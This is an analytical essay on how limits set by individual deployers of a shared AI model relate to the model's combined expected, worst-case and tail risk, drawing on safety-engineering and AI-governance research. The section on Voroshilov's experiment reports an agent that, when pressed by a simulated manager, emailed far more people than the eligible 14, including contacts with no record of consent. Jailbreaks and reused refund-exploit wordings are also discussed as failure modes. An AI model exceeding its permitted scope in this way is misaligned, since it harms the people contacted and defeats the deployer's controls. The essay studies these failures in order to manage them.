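# Operating Limits Set by Each Deployer and the Total Risk of a Shared AI Model

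## How one model comes to serve many deployers

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, such as summarising a contract, answering a shopper's question and writing code. Its behaviour comes mainly from its weights, the numbers set during training. The provider is the company that develops the model and supplies it to others. A deployer is an organisation that uses the model under its own authority in a particular product or task. Each such use is a deployment, with its own instructions, tools, data and users, and many deployments can run identical weights at once. The EU AI Act and some US state laws attach legal duties to versions of the provider and deployer roles.

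A deployer can restrict its own deployment. A retailer might let an assistant look up orders but cap the refunds it can issue, while a hospital might let the same model draft letters but not handle prescriptions. The declared conditions, permissions and limits of one deployment form its operating envelope, an idea from automated driving, where designers state the road layouts, speeds and weather a vehicle can handle. The retailer's cap does not apply to the hospital's copy, so the model's total risk, meaning the risk from all its deployments together, depends on a set of copies that no single deployer controls. It also depends on whether those copies fail at the same time.

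### The chain from provider to user

This problem was rare with older AI systems. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers used to train a model to answer a single question, such as whether to approve a loan or whether an image shows a cancerous cell, on data gathered for it. Governing the model was therefore the same as governing its use. With a general-purpose model these are separate tasks, because many organisations can use the same model to solve many problems.

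The provider can offer the model through an interface or as a download. With an interface, the weights stay on computers that the provider or a cloud company runs, and the deployer's software sends text over the network and receives the model's answer. With a download, the provider publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run, copy or retrain them.

To set up its assistant, the retailer writes standing instructions, known as a system prompt, that set the model's role and rule out certain topics. It connects tools, such as an order database and a refund function, and decides what each may do. It may also supply documents for the model to consult, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples from the business. When a customer types a complaint, the retailer's software sends it to the model along with the standing instructions and the earlier conversation.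 If the model returns text requesting a $40 refund, the retailer's code determines whether the payment goes out. That code can enforce a refund cap regardless of what the model returns, but if the cap appears only in the instructions, it holds only when the model follows them.

Providers are often deployers too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing that its platform gives customers the same building blocks it uses for its own applications. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) gives examples of what customers might build, such as an agency's reporting system, a retailer's customer service bot or an advertising-technology firm's campaign assistant. Anthropic itself sells a coding agent and an office agent that reads files and works through other applications.

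The largest providers reach a sizeable part of the world's population. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users in late September, and OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports 2.5 million businesses. When the company announced a smaller business total in *1 million businesses putting AI to work*, it counted every organisation that pays for business use, whether it buys ChatGPT for work or calls the models through the developer platform. Many of those businesses may have built nothing of their own, while others may run dozens of separate deployments. OpenAI also offers several models at once, so these figures show the provider's reach and set only an upper limit on the reach of any one set of weights. Rijo reports a smaller number of large accounts at Anthropic, with 11,900 customers above $100,000.

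### Shared controls and local controls

Safety engineers traditionally assess a system for the setting where it will be used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, illustrate this with a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. McDermid and colleagues call this kind of assessment downstream safety. Upstream safety is work on the model itself, before anyone has decided how it will be used: testing its capabilities, attacking it to find weaknesses, and training it to behave better.

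Upstream controls differ in which copies of a model they cover. Safety training changes the weights, so its effects carry over to every copy, though anyone who holds the weights can retrain them and may weaken or remove those effects. Providers can also filter incoming requests, monitor accounts and cut off customers. These controls can cover every deployment that uses the provider's interface, but not copies that run elsewhere. This is one reason providers guard their weights. McDermid and colleagues describe a Google DeepMind framework that pairs deployment controls with security measures against theft of the weights, because a thief could replicate the model and exploit its full capability.

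Local controls exist in one deployment only. Examples are the refund cap, a rule that a person must approve each payment, a restriction to signed-in staff, and the absence of a tool. They can reduce risk considerably. Piorkowski and colleagues note that attacks through malicious prompts matter less when a firm uses a model internally and governs who can use it, and that misuse matters more once outside users can write part of the prompt. They also describe a model that occasionally summarises documents falsely. The error may be trivial to somebody reading a film review at home but serious to somebody relying on a summary of a legal contract, though the model's tendency to make it is the same for both. In their scheme, such a risk stays "inherent" to the model when the use changes, although fine-tuning or added safeguards can make it more or less relevant.

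A flaw in the shared model's weights can appear in many deployments at once. Engineers call this pattern common-cause failure, in which one underlying problem, such as a flood or a loss of cooling, brings down several systems at nearly the same time or in a highly correlated way. McDermid and colleagues apply the idea to a company that builds a risk control by adapting the same general-purpose model it is trying to control, either by fine-tuning it or by connecting it to a store of documents. The underlying model's limitations might then affect the control and the thing it controls in the same way. They suspect that even two "different" models share limitations if their developers trained them on the same data. They raise these as matters to investigate and report no measurements. Still, a deployer that uses a second copy of the model to check the first has a local control that shares some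 of the first copy's weaknesses, while a refund cap in ordinary code does not depend on the model in this way.

Neither the provider of a model nor the companies that deploy it have all the information needed to judge its risks. Piorkowski and colleagues observe that companies which acquire a model often receive little detail on how the provider built it and evaluated its risks, beyond documentation and public benchmarks. The provider must judge the model without knowing what systems it will become part of. McDermid and colleagues describe a similar problem in car making, where a manufacturer might fit an electric motor to each wheel, fit a single one to the rear axle, or use a mixture of the two. They found that analysing every possible arrangement was harder than analysing one actual car. A general-purpose model has far more possible arrangements than the motor.

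### Three meanings of total risk

"Total risk" can mean the expected harm, the chance of at least one disaster, or the size of the worst outcomes. One can rise while another falls, so anyone making a claim about total risk has to say which they mean.

Let a model have n deployments, and let Hᵢ be the harm from deployment i in a year. Expected harm is an average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability, and it obeys a simple rule:

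E[H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ] = E[H₁] + E[H₂] + … + E[Hₙ]

This holds whether or not the failures are independent, but only if two failures together do exactly as much damage as the same two failures would separately. Failures can do more damage together, because patients can go to another pharmacy when one pharmacy's ordering system goes down, but not when every pharmacy's system goes down on the same morning. Harms can also overlap, as when two deployments leak the same person's address.

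For the chance of at least one disaster, let pᵢ be the chance that deployment i has one during the year. Whatever the connections between deployments, the chance that at least one of them fails cannot be smaller than the largest single pᵢ, and cannot be larger than the sum:

P(at least one) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

If the failures are independent, the exact value is one minus the chance that every deployment gets through the year:

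P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Tail risk concerns how bad the worst years are. A common measure is expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes. The separate pᵢ are not enough to calculate it, because it also depends on whether failures coincide.

Suppose 1,000 deployments each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, a little under the 10% that comes from adding the chances. Most years with any failure have only one. Suppose instead that all the failures come from one fault in the shared weights, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year. The chance of at least one failure drops to 0.01%, but when the fault occurs, all 1,000 deployments fail together. The expected number of failures is 0.1 a year in both cases.

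Real deployments presumably lie between these extremes. The middle row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which a shared fault accounts for a tenth of each deployment's risk and independent local causes account for the rest.

| Cause of failures | Expected failures per year | Chance of at least one | Average failures in the worst 1% of years | Average failures in the worst 0.01% of years |
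|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1.5 | 3 |
| One tenth shared | 0.1 | 8.6% | 2.4 | 103 |
| All shared | 0.1 | 0.01% | 10 | 1,000 |

The middle row is the troubling one because someone watching these deployments for a decade or two would probably see one or two isolated failures, much as if all the failures were independent. They would have little reason to suspect a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that all 1,000 fail at once. The cut-off for the tail also matters. Averages over the worst 1% of years are nearly the same for the first two rows, but averages over the worst 0.01% differ by a factor of more than thirty.

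An equal expected number of failures guarantees equal expected harm only if the harms from separate failures add. If damage instead grew with the square of the number of failures in a year, so that ten failures did a hundred times the damage of one, expected damage would be about 0.11 units with independent failures and 100 units with a single shared fault.

The pᵢ in these formulas are chances of actual harm in a particular setting, and testing the model by itself does not measure them. McDermid and colleagues note that traditional safety targets may allow at most one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours, while jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training, have succeeded tens of per cent of the time in evaluations of AI models. In their view, whether that gap is alarming depends on the context in which the model is used. A jailbroken shopping assistant that can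 only look up the customer's own orders can do little serious damage through the shop's systems.

A deployer's limits act on its own pᵢ, and well-drawn limits can make it much smaller. If every deployer could state its expected harm accurately, the sum would be the model's total expected harm, provided the harms add and no deployment is left out. The deployers' failure chances would only give a range for the chance of at least one disaster, from 0.01% to 10% in the example. They would barely constrain the tail, because all three rows of the table look identical from inside any one deployment.

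Suppose a deployer's limits work exactly as declared. In actual cases, from customer service to banking, how much can we learn from them about the model's total risk in each of the three senses? Who has the information to work out the rest?

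## A customer-service agent with a declared operating envelope

Suppose the retailer lets its assistant pay refunds without asking a member of staff to approve each one. The assistant is now an agent, a model that works through a task in several steps, calling tools and reacting to the results. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, drew on talks with online marketplaces, insurers and financial firms and found two dominant ways of using agents. In one, staff use agents internally and can check the output. In the other, an agent deals with outsiders under strict limits, for instance answering customers' queries from a procedure handbook. The refund agent belongs to the second group, and the retailer might declare this envelope for it:

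| Part of the envelope | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Look up an order, check whether a return has arrived, refund the original card, write a case note |
| Prohibited actions | Refund a different card, change a price or address, issue store credit |
| Spending limits | $100 per refund, one refund per order, $20,000 a day in total |
| Accounts and data | The customer's own orders from the past 90 days; no stored card numbers |
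| Users | Signed-in customers writing in English through the shop's website |
| Handover to a person | Any claim above $100, suspected fraud, a disputed delivery, any mention of injury |
| Configuration | One named model version, one set of instructions, one set of tools |

Code can enforce the spending and data limits, as with the refund cap described earlier, but it cannot reliably detect that a customer has mentioned an injury, so that handover depends on the model. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which catalogues the boundary settings of 16 production systems, notes that limits written in natural language are easy to write but depend on the model in the same way.

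### From driving conditions to general-purpose models

The operational design domain is the forerunner of the operating envelope in automated driving. NIST, the US standards agency, traces the idea to the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, a research consortium of carmakers. The usual definition, from the engineering body SAE International's standard J3016, is the operating conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function", as quoted in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023). These can include restrictions on weather, place, time of day, traffic and type of road. In 2021 NIST proposed a more detailed "operating envelope specification", a structured description of the driving environment from which testers could calculate how a vehicle would perform.

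Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending operational design domains to AI systems in general. Khlaaf argued that most auditors examined a model's general properties without asking where it would be used, and that the number of possible applications made its risks intractable. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by approving a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general. Khlaaf's domain covers the application, the people involved, the interfaces through which harm can arise, the protected characteristics of those affected and the assets at stake. Anyone deploying a general-purpose model for several uses would need a separate risk assessment for each.

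Driving is an imperfect analogy because a car can measure its speed and detect rain, whereas deciding whether a customer's message is an ordinary refund request takes interpretation. The agent's own model often does the interpreting, so the agent may leave its operating envelope without any instrument detecting it.

Luong Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, give the envelope a formal definition, as a list of five components:

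E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

Π is the set of actions the agent may take, and Σ is the set of subjects it may reason about. Φ contains safety properties that must hold throughout every run, such as "refunds on an order never exceed the price paid". Γ contains the regulations that bind its decisions, which here are consumer and payments law. Λ is the level of autonomy, from L0, where the agent only makes suggestions, to L3, where it acts alone and reports afterwards. The refund agent is at L2, so it acts within set boundaries and escalates when unsure.

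A run of the agent is a sequence of states s and actions a. It complies with the envelope only if, at every step i:

- aᵢ is in Π;
- the subject matter of sᵢ lies within Σ;
- every property in Φ holds in sᵢ;
- aᵢ satisfies every rule in Γ, given sᵢ.

One bad step fails the run, so an agent that handles nine steps correctly and then refunds the wrong card has left its envelope. Luong Tuan and Sanyal use the autonomy level to set the testing requirements, not as one of the conditions. More autonomous agents are tested on more scenarios and need a higher score to pass.

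Their five components do not include the model version. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, tie each claim to an exact deployment, defined by the model and its version, the surrounding software, the tools, the credentials, the accountable owner and the date. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) also includes model and tool versions in the envelope, along with excluded cases. Hsu and colleagues also want evidence that the limits work in practice. If a bank requires a person to approve every material action but the logs show staff approving by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

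### What a clean test supports

Suppose the retailer gives the agent 3,000 test requests and sees no failures. This result supports the claim that, in this configuration and on requests like those tested, the agent's failure rate is below some value p. A short calculation gives p.

Assume that the tests are independent and that the agent fails each one with probability p. The chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

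(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which gives a bound of 1 in 1,000 for 3,000 clean tests. If the true failure rate were higher than that, the retailer would see a clean result less than 5% of the time. The true rate could be far lower, or zero. A single failure would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

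Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. The number of tests needed grows quickly as the target failure rate falls. Kalra and Paddock applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not supply this evidence.

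The bound assumes that the test results are independent, which they are not when test writers produce many variations on a few situations, as they often do. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of unsafe behaviour by workplace agents, has 328 cases built from 76 source tasks, so it calculates its margins of error by resampling whole tasks. If the retailer's 3,000 requests were 30 rewordings of each of 100 situations, and all the rewordings of a situation passed or failed together, the retailer would in effect have 100 tests, and the bound would rise from 0.1% to 3%. The *AgentS4D* results also support tying the claim to one configuration, because putting the same model in different software changed how often it behaved safely.

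A clean result also means little unless the check would have caught a failure. For medical trials that report no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A retailer that checks only whether refunds stay under $100 will miss refunds paid on forged receipts.

Khlaaf raises a more basic objection to measuring software this way. Hardware wears out at random, at rates engineers can measure, but software fails systematically, because a design flaw produces the same fault whenever the right conditions arise. The retailer can partly answer this by drawing its test requests at random from real traffic, since p then measures how often customers happen to trigger a flaw. But customers can change what they ask. If somebody discovers a wording that always gets an undeserved refund and posts it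 online, the failure rate can jump overnight without any change to the agent.

The hard spending limits are valuable in that situation because they do not depend on the test results. With 100,000 requests a year, a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 means fewer than 100 expected failures. If each one is a mistaken refund of at most $100, the expected loss is under $10,000. If the posted wording works every time, that estimate is useless, but the agent still cannot pay out more than $20,000 in a day. However, Reid and colleagues point out that tight limits leave an agent less flexibility to solve problems.

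### A test of scoping at a simulated small firm

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) measured the effect of writing an agent's limits into its instructions. The agent had to email quarterly performance updates for a fictional Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff. It could search a database of 415 invented contacts, but only 14 met all three conditions for receiving the email: being a current client, being a professional investor and having consented to marketing.

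One version of the instructions stated these conditions in one sentence. The other said only that the agent helped with client communications and quarterly reporting, which Voroshilov considers typical of small firms. A simulated manager then sent up to six increasingly impatient messages about the low number of emails. None of the messages gave permission to break the rules. Voroshilov ran each version 15 times with a DeepSeek model.

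| | Conditions stated | Conditions left out |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that searched beyond the eligible group | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Runs that emailed people outside it | 4 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

If the wording made no difference, a gap as large as the one in the second row would arise by chance about once in 400 such experiments. Voroshilov's abstract compares 13 runs with 2, but the 2 comes from a milder version with three messages. In the worst run, the agent emailed 220 people, 131 of whom had no demonstrable record of consent. Every email was well written and had the right figures, so a compliance officer reading them one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

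Voroshilov then added four controls to the agent with vague instructions: a statement of purpose repeated at every turn, a contact search that refused queries outside the eligible group, a log, and a check before each email. The agent emailed no one ineligible in any run, and in 13 of 15 runs it reached exactly the 14 eligible people. With only the log and the email check, the agent tried to email ineligible people between 2 and 12 times per run, and the check blocked every attempt. Voroshilov's claim that each control is sufficient alone is too strong, because the log changed no outcomes, stated conditions by themselves still allowed 4 breaches, and no run tested the restricted search alone.

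The paper's subtitle attributes compliance to deployment practice rather than model capability. The experiment cannot support that comparison, because Voroshilov held the model fixed. The only other model, GPT-4o, ran twice with the vague instructions, and both runs hit a step limit. Comparing the two factors would require testing several models under both sets of instructions. The study also covers only one task at one invented firm. Voroshilov wrote the pressure messages, was the only person to score breaches, and has a commercial interest in AI governance advice. The study does give good evidence that one sentence from the deployer can greatly change how often the same model breaks the rules.

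### Risks outside the claim

The clean tests apply only to the retailer's deployment. A second shop with the same model and instructions could get different results because it has different customers and records. Voroshilov saw results differ when only the data changed. With one set of contacts, the agent followed the consent rule but relaxed the requirement for professional investors. With another, in which very few eligible people had consented, it dropped the consent rule in all 15 runs.

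People can also reach the same weights through other products or downloaded copies. A fraudster whom the refund agent turns away could use one of these to write a convincing fake receipt, then submit it to the shop with a new refund claim.

The claim also expires when the model changes. Hsu and colleagues describe a bank whose vendor releases a new model version. The bank suspends its agent's reliability profile until it has retested the agent. In their worked examples, a profile expires after a month even if nothing changes.

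The tests also do not show whether any remaining failures would happen together. An agent that fails once in 2,000 cases would still pass all 3,000 tests about 22% of the time, so the clean result does not rule out that failure rate. Those failures might be unrelated slips, which would cost the retailer a few refunds a month, or they might come from one rarely triggered flaw, which could affect many customers on the same afternoon, at this shop and at others. Deployers could pool their tests to get a tighter upper bound on the failure rate, but the bound would not tell them which kind of failure they had.

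### Adding up one firm's own exposure

The retailer can do much more inside its own business. Suppose it has two other agents, one that sends replacement goods and one that gives store credit. A customer with one broken lamp might get a refund, a replacement and a credit while all three agents stay within their envelopes. Under *AI-GRACE*, a method for approving agents proposed by Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), the organisation would consider total exposure, simultaneous actions and their order before authorising an envelope. Their example is a fictional bank, where an investment agent must not spend money that the customer needs for an approved bill. They have not yet tested whether the method improves real decisions.

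The retailer could keep a shared record for each order and have every payment tool check it first. It could also add up the agents' daily limits. If these are $20,000 in refunds, $15,000 in goods and $5,000 in credit, the retailer can lose at most $40,000 a day through those channels. This holds even if one flaw in the shared model makes all three agents fail at once, so the retailer does not need to estimate how closely their failures are linked. It could lower the maximum by setting a joint limit in the payment software. But the total leaves out harms with no spending limit, such as a leaked home address or bad advice about a faulty heater.

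The sum also depends on a complete list of agents, which large firms may struggle to keep. Hsu and colleagues cite the bank BNY, which reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on one internal platform. If the platform gives new agents overly broad access, they all share the same fault, but it appears in none of their separate profiles. Hsu and colleagues therefore propose a profile for the platform itself, with a software-enforced ceiling on what any agent built there can do. A single agent that exceeds the ceiling would disprove the claim in the platform's profile and void every profile that relies on it.

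Even within one company, one team's evidence does not automatically apply to another team's deployment. Cuneo and colleagues would let a team reuse another team's tests after checking that they still apply, but would require it to get its own authorisation to deploy.

All these measures rely on the retailer's control over its own agents. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance, in which one organisation can inspect and change every agent in a system. Even a single refund conversation can fall outside this definition, if the customer sends their own agent to make the claim. The retailer also has no access to the settings or logs of the other companies that use the same weights. It may not know who those companies are, what they allow the model to do or whether their limits work. If a wording that defeats the refund agent spreads to other shops, the retailer can state its own maximum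 loss for the day, but not the other shops' losses.

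## Phishing emails and the argument that safety is not a property of the model

Limits on a refund agent make sense because the danger from a model depends partly on where people use it and what they let it do. Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) took this idea much further in *AI safety is not a model property*, arguing that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge safety by examining a model alone. They argued that a safety question has no clear meaning without a context, so developers can achieve only so much by trying to build safety into the weights.

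### An ordinary email

A phishing email tricks its recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment, often so that the sender can steal a password. It might tell an employee that a project deadline is urgent and the details are attached. Colleagues send each other messages like this every day. Only the attachment is malicious, and a person can ask a model to write the email without showing it the attachment.

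In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. A developer could reliably prevent this only by making the model refuse to write emails, which would also rule out marketing and routine office work. Better safety training would not help, because a phisher can send exactly the request that an honest user would send, whereas a jailbreak exploits a weakness that developers might repair.

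They give two more examples. A propagandist can ask for an accurate news summary and add the misleading context afterwards. A would-be bioterrorist would mostly ask about synthetic biology in general, so a developer who wanted to be sure of not helping would have to block all bioengineering. The biology example is weaker than the phishing email example, because some steps towards a weapon presumably have few innocent uses, and refusing to help with only those steps would hardly hinder honest biologists.

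Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where attackers use a model's outputs. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of known malicious web addresses, which have existed for a couple of decades. A scanner can inspect an email's link, which the model never receives. It also works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the message.

### When a refusal is worth its cost

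Narayanan and Kapoor restrict the argument mainly to misuse. They think it applies less strongly to accidents and bias, and they see sense in studying models to understand wrong legal or medical advice. Even within misuse, they make exceptions for outputs that are harmful however people use them, such as sexual images of children and copyrighted text that a model has memorised.

Narayanan and Kapoor first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, then withdrew it after a reader objected that a model cannot determine whether the subject consented. A developer can prevent such images only by blocking all nude images. Many developers do this, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it is worthwhile because honest users lose much less than they would if the model refused to write emails.

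Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the deployment. O'Keefe objects to blanket statements that exclude either, and thinks each case needs careful judgment. The two positions are closer than one would guess from their titles, because Narayanan and Kapoor do not regard safety training as useless and their treatment of nude images already weighs one drawback against another.

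That comparison can be written as a rule. For a given kind of request, let q be the share that comes from people who intend harm. Let h be the average extra harm when the model fulfils one of those requests, after allowing for the attacker's other options and for later defences. Let b be the average benefit of fulfilling an honest request. Refusing every request of that kind is worthwhile if:

q × h > (1 − q) × b

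Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests for a business email comes from a phisher, each phishing email causes $200 of extra harm on average, and an honest email is worth $1 to its author. Refusing would prevent 2 cents of harm per request and destroy about $1 of benefit. For a laboratory technique with few uses outside weapons, suppose 1 request in 100,000 is malicious but the expected extra harm from each malicious request is $100 million. Refusing would then prevent $1,000 of harm per request, which could easily exceed the benefit to honest users. These figures are invented, and for rare catastrophes the real share of malicious requests and the extra harm from each are very hard to estimate.

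The rule favours action at the model level when the request itself reveals the danger, when honest users lose little, or when the harm is so severe that waiting for a later defence is too risky. The refusal also has to still work after the model is retrained. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that one copy stripped of its safeguards can spread to many users, and that even harmless fine-tuning on common datasets can accidentally weaken safeguards.

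Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes model weights. They accept that the same capabilities can carry very different risks in different settings, but they still favour scrutiny of the model. They conclude that a developer that will have no control after release should set stricter limits on dangerous capabilities before release.

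### Marginal risk

The h in the rule counts only extra harm because a phisher without one model may use another, or a template. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a paper on which Narayanan was also an author, made this idea the centre of a method for assessing downloadable models. They define marginal risk as the extent to which these models increase the risk from deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness, lists the method's six steps. For phishing, they might look like this:

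1. Specify the threat, such as criminals who send tailored emails to a company's staff to steal passwords.
2. Estimate how often such attacks succeed without downloadable models.
3. List the existing defences, such as email filters and login codes.
4. Look for evidence that criminals with the model steal more than criminals without it.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the increase.
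6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk in most of them. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say the group judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities and substantial for sexual images made without consent.

The cybersecurity judgement concerned models available in early 2024 and was made in the expectation that such risks would change as models and defences improved. By June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, were warning that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think powerful offensive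 tools can be restricted to benign users.

Marginal risk helps with decisions about one model, but it cannot be added up to give the total. Let R(S) be the expected yearly harm when a set S of models is available. The marginal risk of model i is:

R(S) − R(S without i)

Suppose phishing causes $10 million of harm a year without AI and $30 million if criminals have any one of three equally good models. Withdrawing one model leaves the harm at $30 million, so each model has a marginal risk of zero, although the three together add $20 million. Each provider could truthfully report that its model made no difference, and each company that built an email assistant on one of the models could report the same about its assistant.

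A series of releases creates a similar problem when assessors compare each new model only with those already available. If every release raises the harm by 5%, ten releases raise it by 63%, though assessors never see an increase above 5%. They can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the level of harm before any of the models existed.

### The host's view of an account

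Narayanan and Kapoor see monitoring as a possible safety advantage of closed models. One email may look harmless, but hundreds of requests from the same account can reveal what the user is doing, and an analyst can review them together instead of judging each one in a moment. The analyst may also be able to link the account to an attack that has already happened, such as a disinformation campaign that used outputs from the account.

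Suppose 1 account in 10,000 belongs to a phisher. A single email about an urgent deadline barely changes the odds, because honest users write those too. But suppose the account's history has ten features, such as messages in the names of many unrelated companies, each three times as common among phishers as among other users. If the features are independent, the odds become:

(1 / 9,999) × 3¹⁰ ≈ 5.9

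This corresponds to a probability of about 86%. Real features overlap, so the evidence would usually be weaker. A security firm that sends fake phishing emails to train its clients' staff would show many of the same features, so a person would still need to investigate.

Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, whether closed or downloadable, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. The host is whoever runs the model on its computers, which may be the provider, a cloud company or a specialist service. Individual deployers cannot do this task. A phisher who uses ten companies' email assistants may look like a light user of each one. If all ten run through the same host, the host could in principle find the pattern, provided the deployers give it a way to tell their users apart.

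Tse and colleagues note that even providers of closed models, who host the models themselves, have a narrow view of what people do with them downstream. Kapoor and colleagues explain that developers of downloadable models do not observe use by default. Developers might arrange monitoring with specialist hosts, which know which models their customers are using. However, healthcare and financial organisations run models locally partly for confidentiality, and central monitoring would remove some of that benefit.

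In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor said there was little reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little about it. The case for assigning this work to hosts therefore rests more on what hosts can observe than on measured success.

### Carrying evidence from the laboratory to the deployment

A deployer also needs to learn from the provider how the model tends to fail. McDermid and colleagues propose linking upstream tests of the model to the downstream assessment of each system. Upstream tests would identify "deviation classes", meaning general ways a model departs from its intended behaviour. The team responsible for a particular use would then work out how each class of deviation could cause harm in that use.

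One such class is distributional shift, when conditions differ from those in the training data. Models struggle with unfamiliar conditions, and the team would turn that general knowledge into a list of specific things to check. For a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany, they would ask whether the road signs differ, whether signs that look alike mean the same thing, and whether the signs are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them.

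McDermid and colleagues suggest adapting HAZOP, a method in which engineers use prompt words to search for possible failures. For an assistant that sends marketing emails, "omission" might mean a missing unsubscribe link, "commission" an email nobody requested, "too much" twenty messages to one customer, and "other than" a message to the wrong list. The team could then ask which of these failures are more likely, given the provider's test results.

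The results would go into a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. McDermid and colleagues sketch one with separate modules for the general-purpose model, the system built around it and the wider ethical questions. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) also takes a whole-system approach and calls for traceable and accountable reasoning. If a provider later found that a test was faulty, deployers with traceable safety cases could identify which of their claims depended on it.

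So far, this is more a research programme than a working method. McDermid and colleagues call deviation classes speculative and say that the usual manual safety analysis is intractable at the scale and pace of general-purpose AI. They also leave some risks outside the individual safety case. For example, a shipping regulator has neither the legal power nor the capacity to consider risks beyond shipping, so they suggest that a national AI regulator should examine risks such as the booking systems for every form of transport failing in the same way at once.

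In *Don't just aim for Frontier Labs*, Emile Delcourt (2026), who works in cybersecurity at a software company, argues that far too much attention goes to the laboratories. Delcourt calls the belief that safety work ends where a company builds the product the "factory-gate fallacy". The essay began as career advice, and in it Delcourt mainly recommends that every organisation using AI should have people with safety and security expertise.

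Delcourt's evidence comes mostly from older industries. Airlines have their own safety staff even though another company built the aircraft. Under US banking guidance from 2011, a bank that uses a quantitative model should manage the risk of error or misuse, whoever built the model. Delcourt also cites a 2025 survey of more than 670 professionals, in which about 77% of organisations were working on AI governance. Roughly half of the governance staff were in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance roles, and Delcourt infers that technical expertise may be lagging.

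These precedents make a good case that operators need their own experts, and Voroshilov's experiment with the asset manager's emails supports the same conclusion. They do not show that operators can manage without central monitoring. In Delcourt's example of drug safety, hospitals, distributors and drug companies all have to report side effects, but a hospital with one unusual case may be unable to tell whether the drug caused it, so someone has to pool the reports. Delcourt accepts that, for AI, it is mostly the laboratories that can find attack patterns across a whole interface, though they cannot observe customers who reach their models through Amazon's Bedrock service.

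### From separate uses to total risk

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a model has no single risk figure apart from its uses. The essay *AI Safety Is a Category Error* compares a model to a hard disk, which may be dangerous if it holds a hospital's only copy of its patient records but acceptable if it holds one of many copies kept in different places. The disk still has a measurable failure rate, which the hospital's engineers need to know. Test results for a model similarly help determine the risk of each use.

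This does not mean that a limit on the risk of each use would limit the total. Let Hᵢ now mean only the harm that deployer i includes in its own assessment, and let U be all the harm that no deployer includes. If the harms add:

E[total] = E[H₁] + E[H₂] + … + E[Hₙ] + E[U]

Limits on the first n terms do not bound E[U], and most harm from phishing would fall in U. An email assistant can write the phishing message while staying inside its operating envelope, and the victim may work for another company, so the deployer may never hear about the theft. U also includes harm from copies of the model that have no declared limits. Requests that are harmless in each deployment can combine to cause harm.

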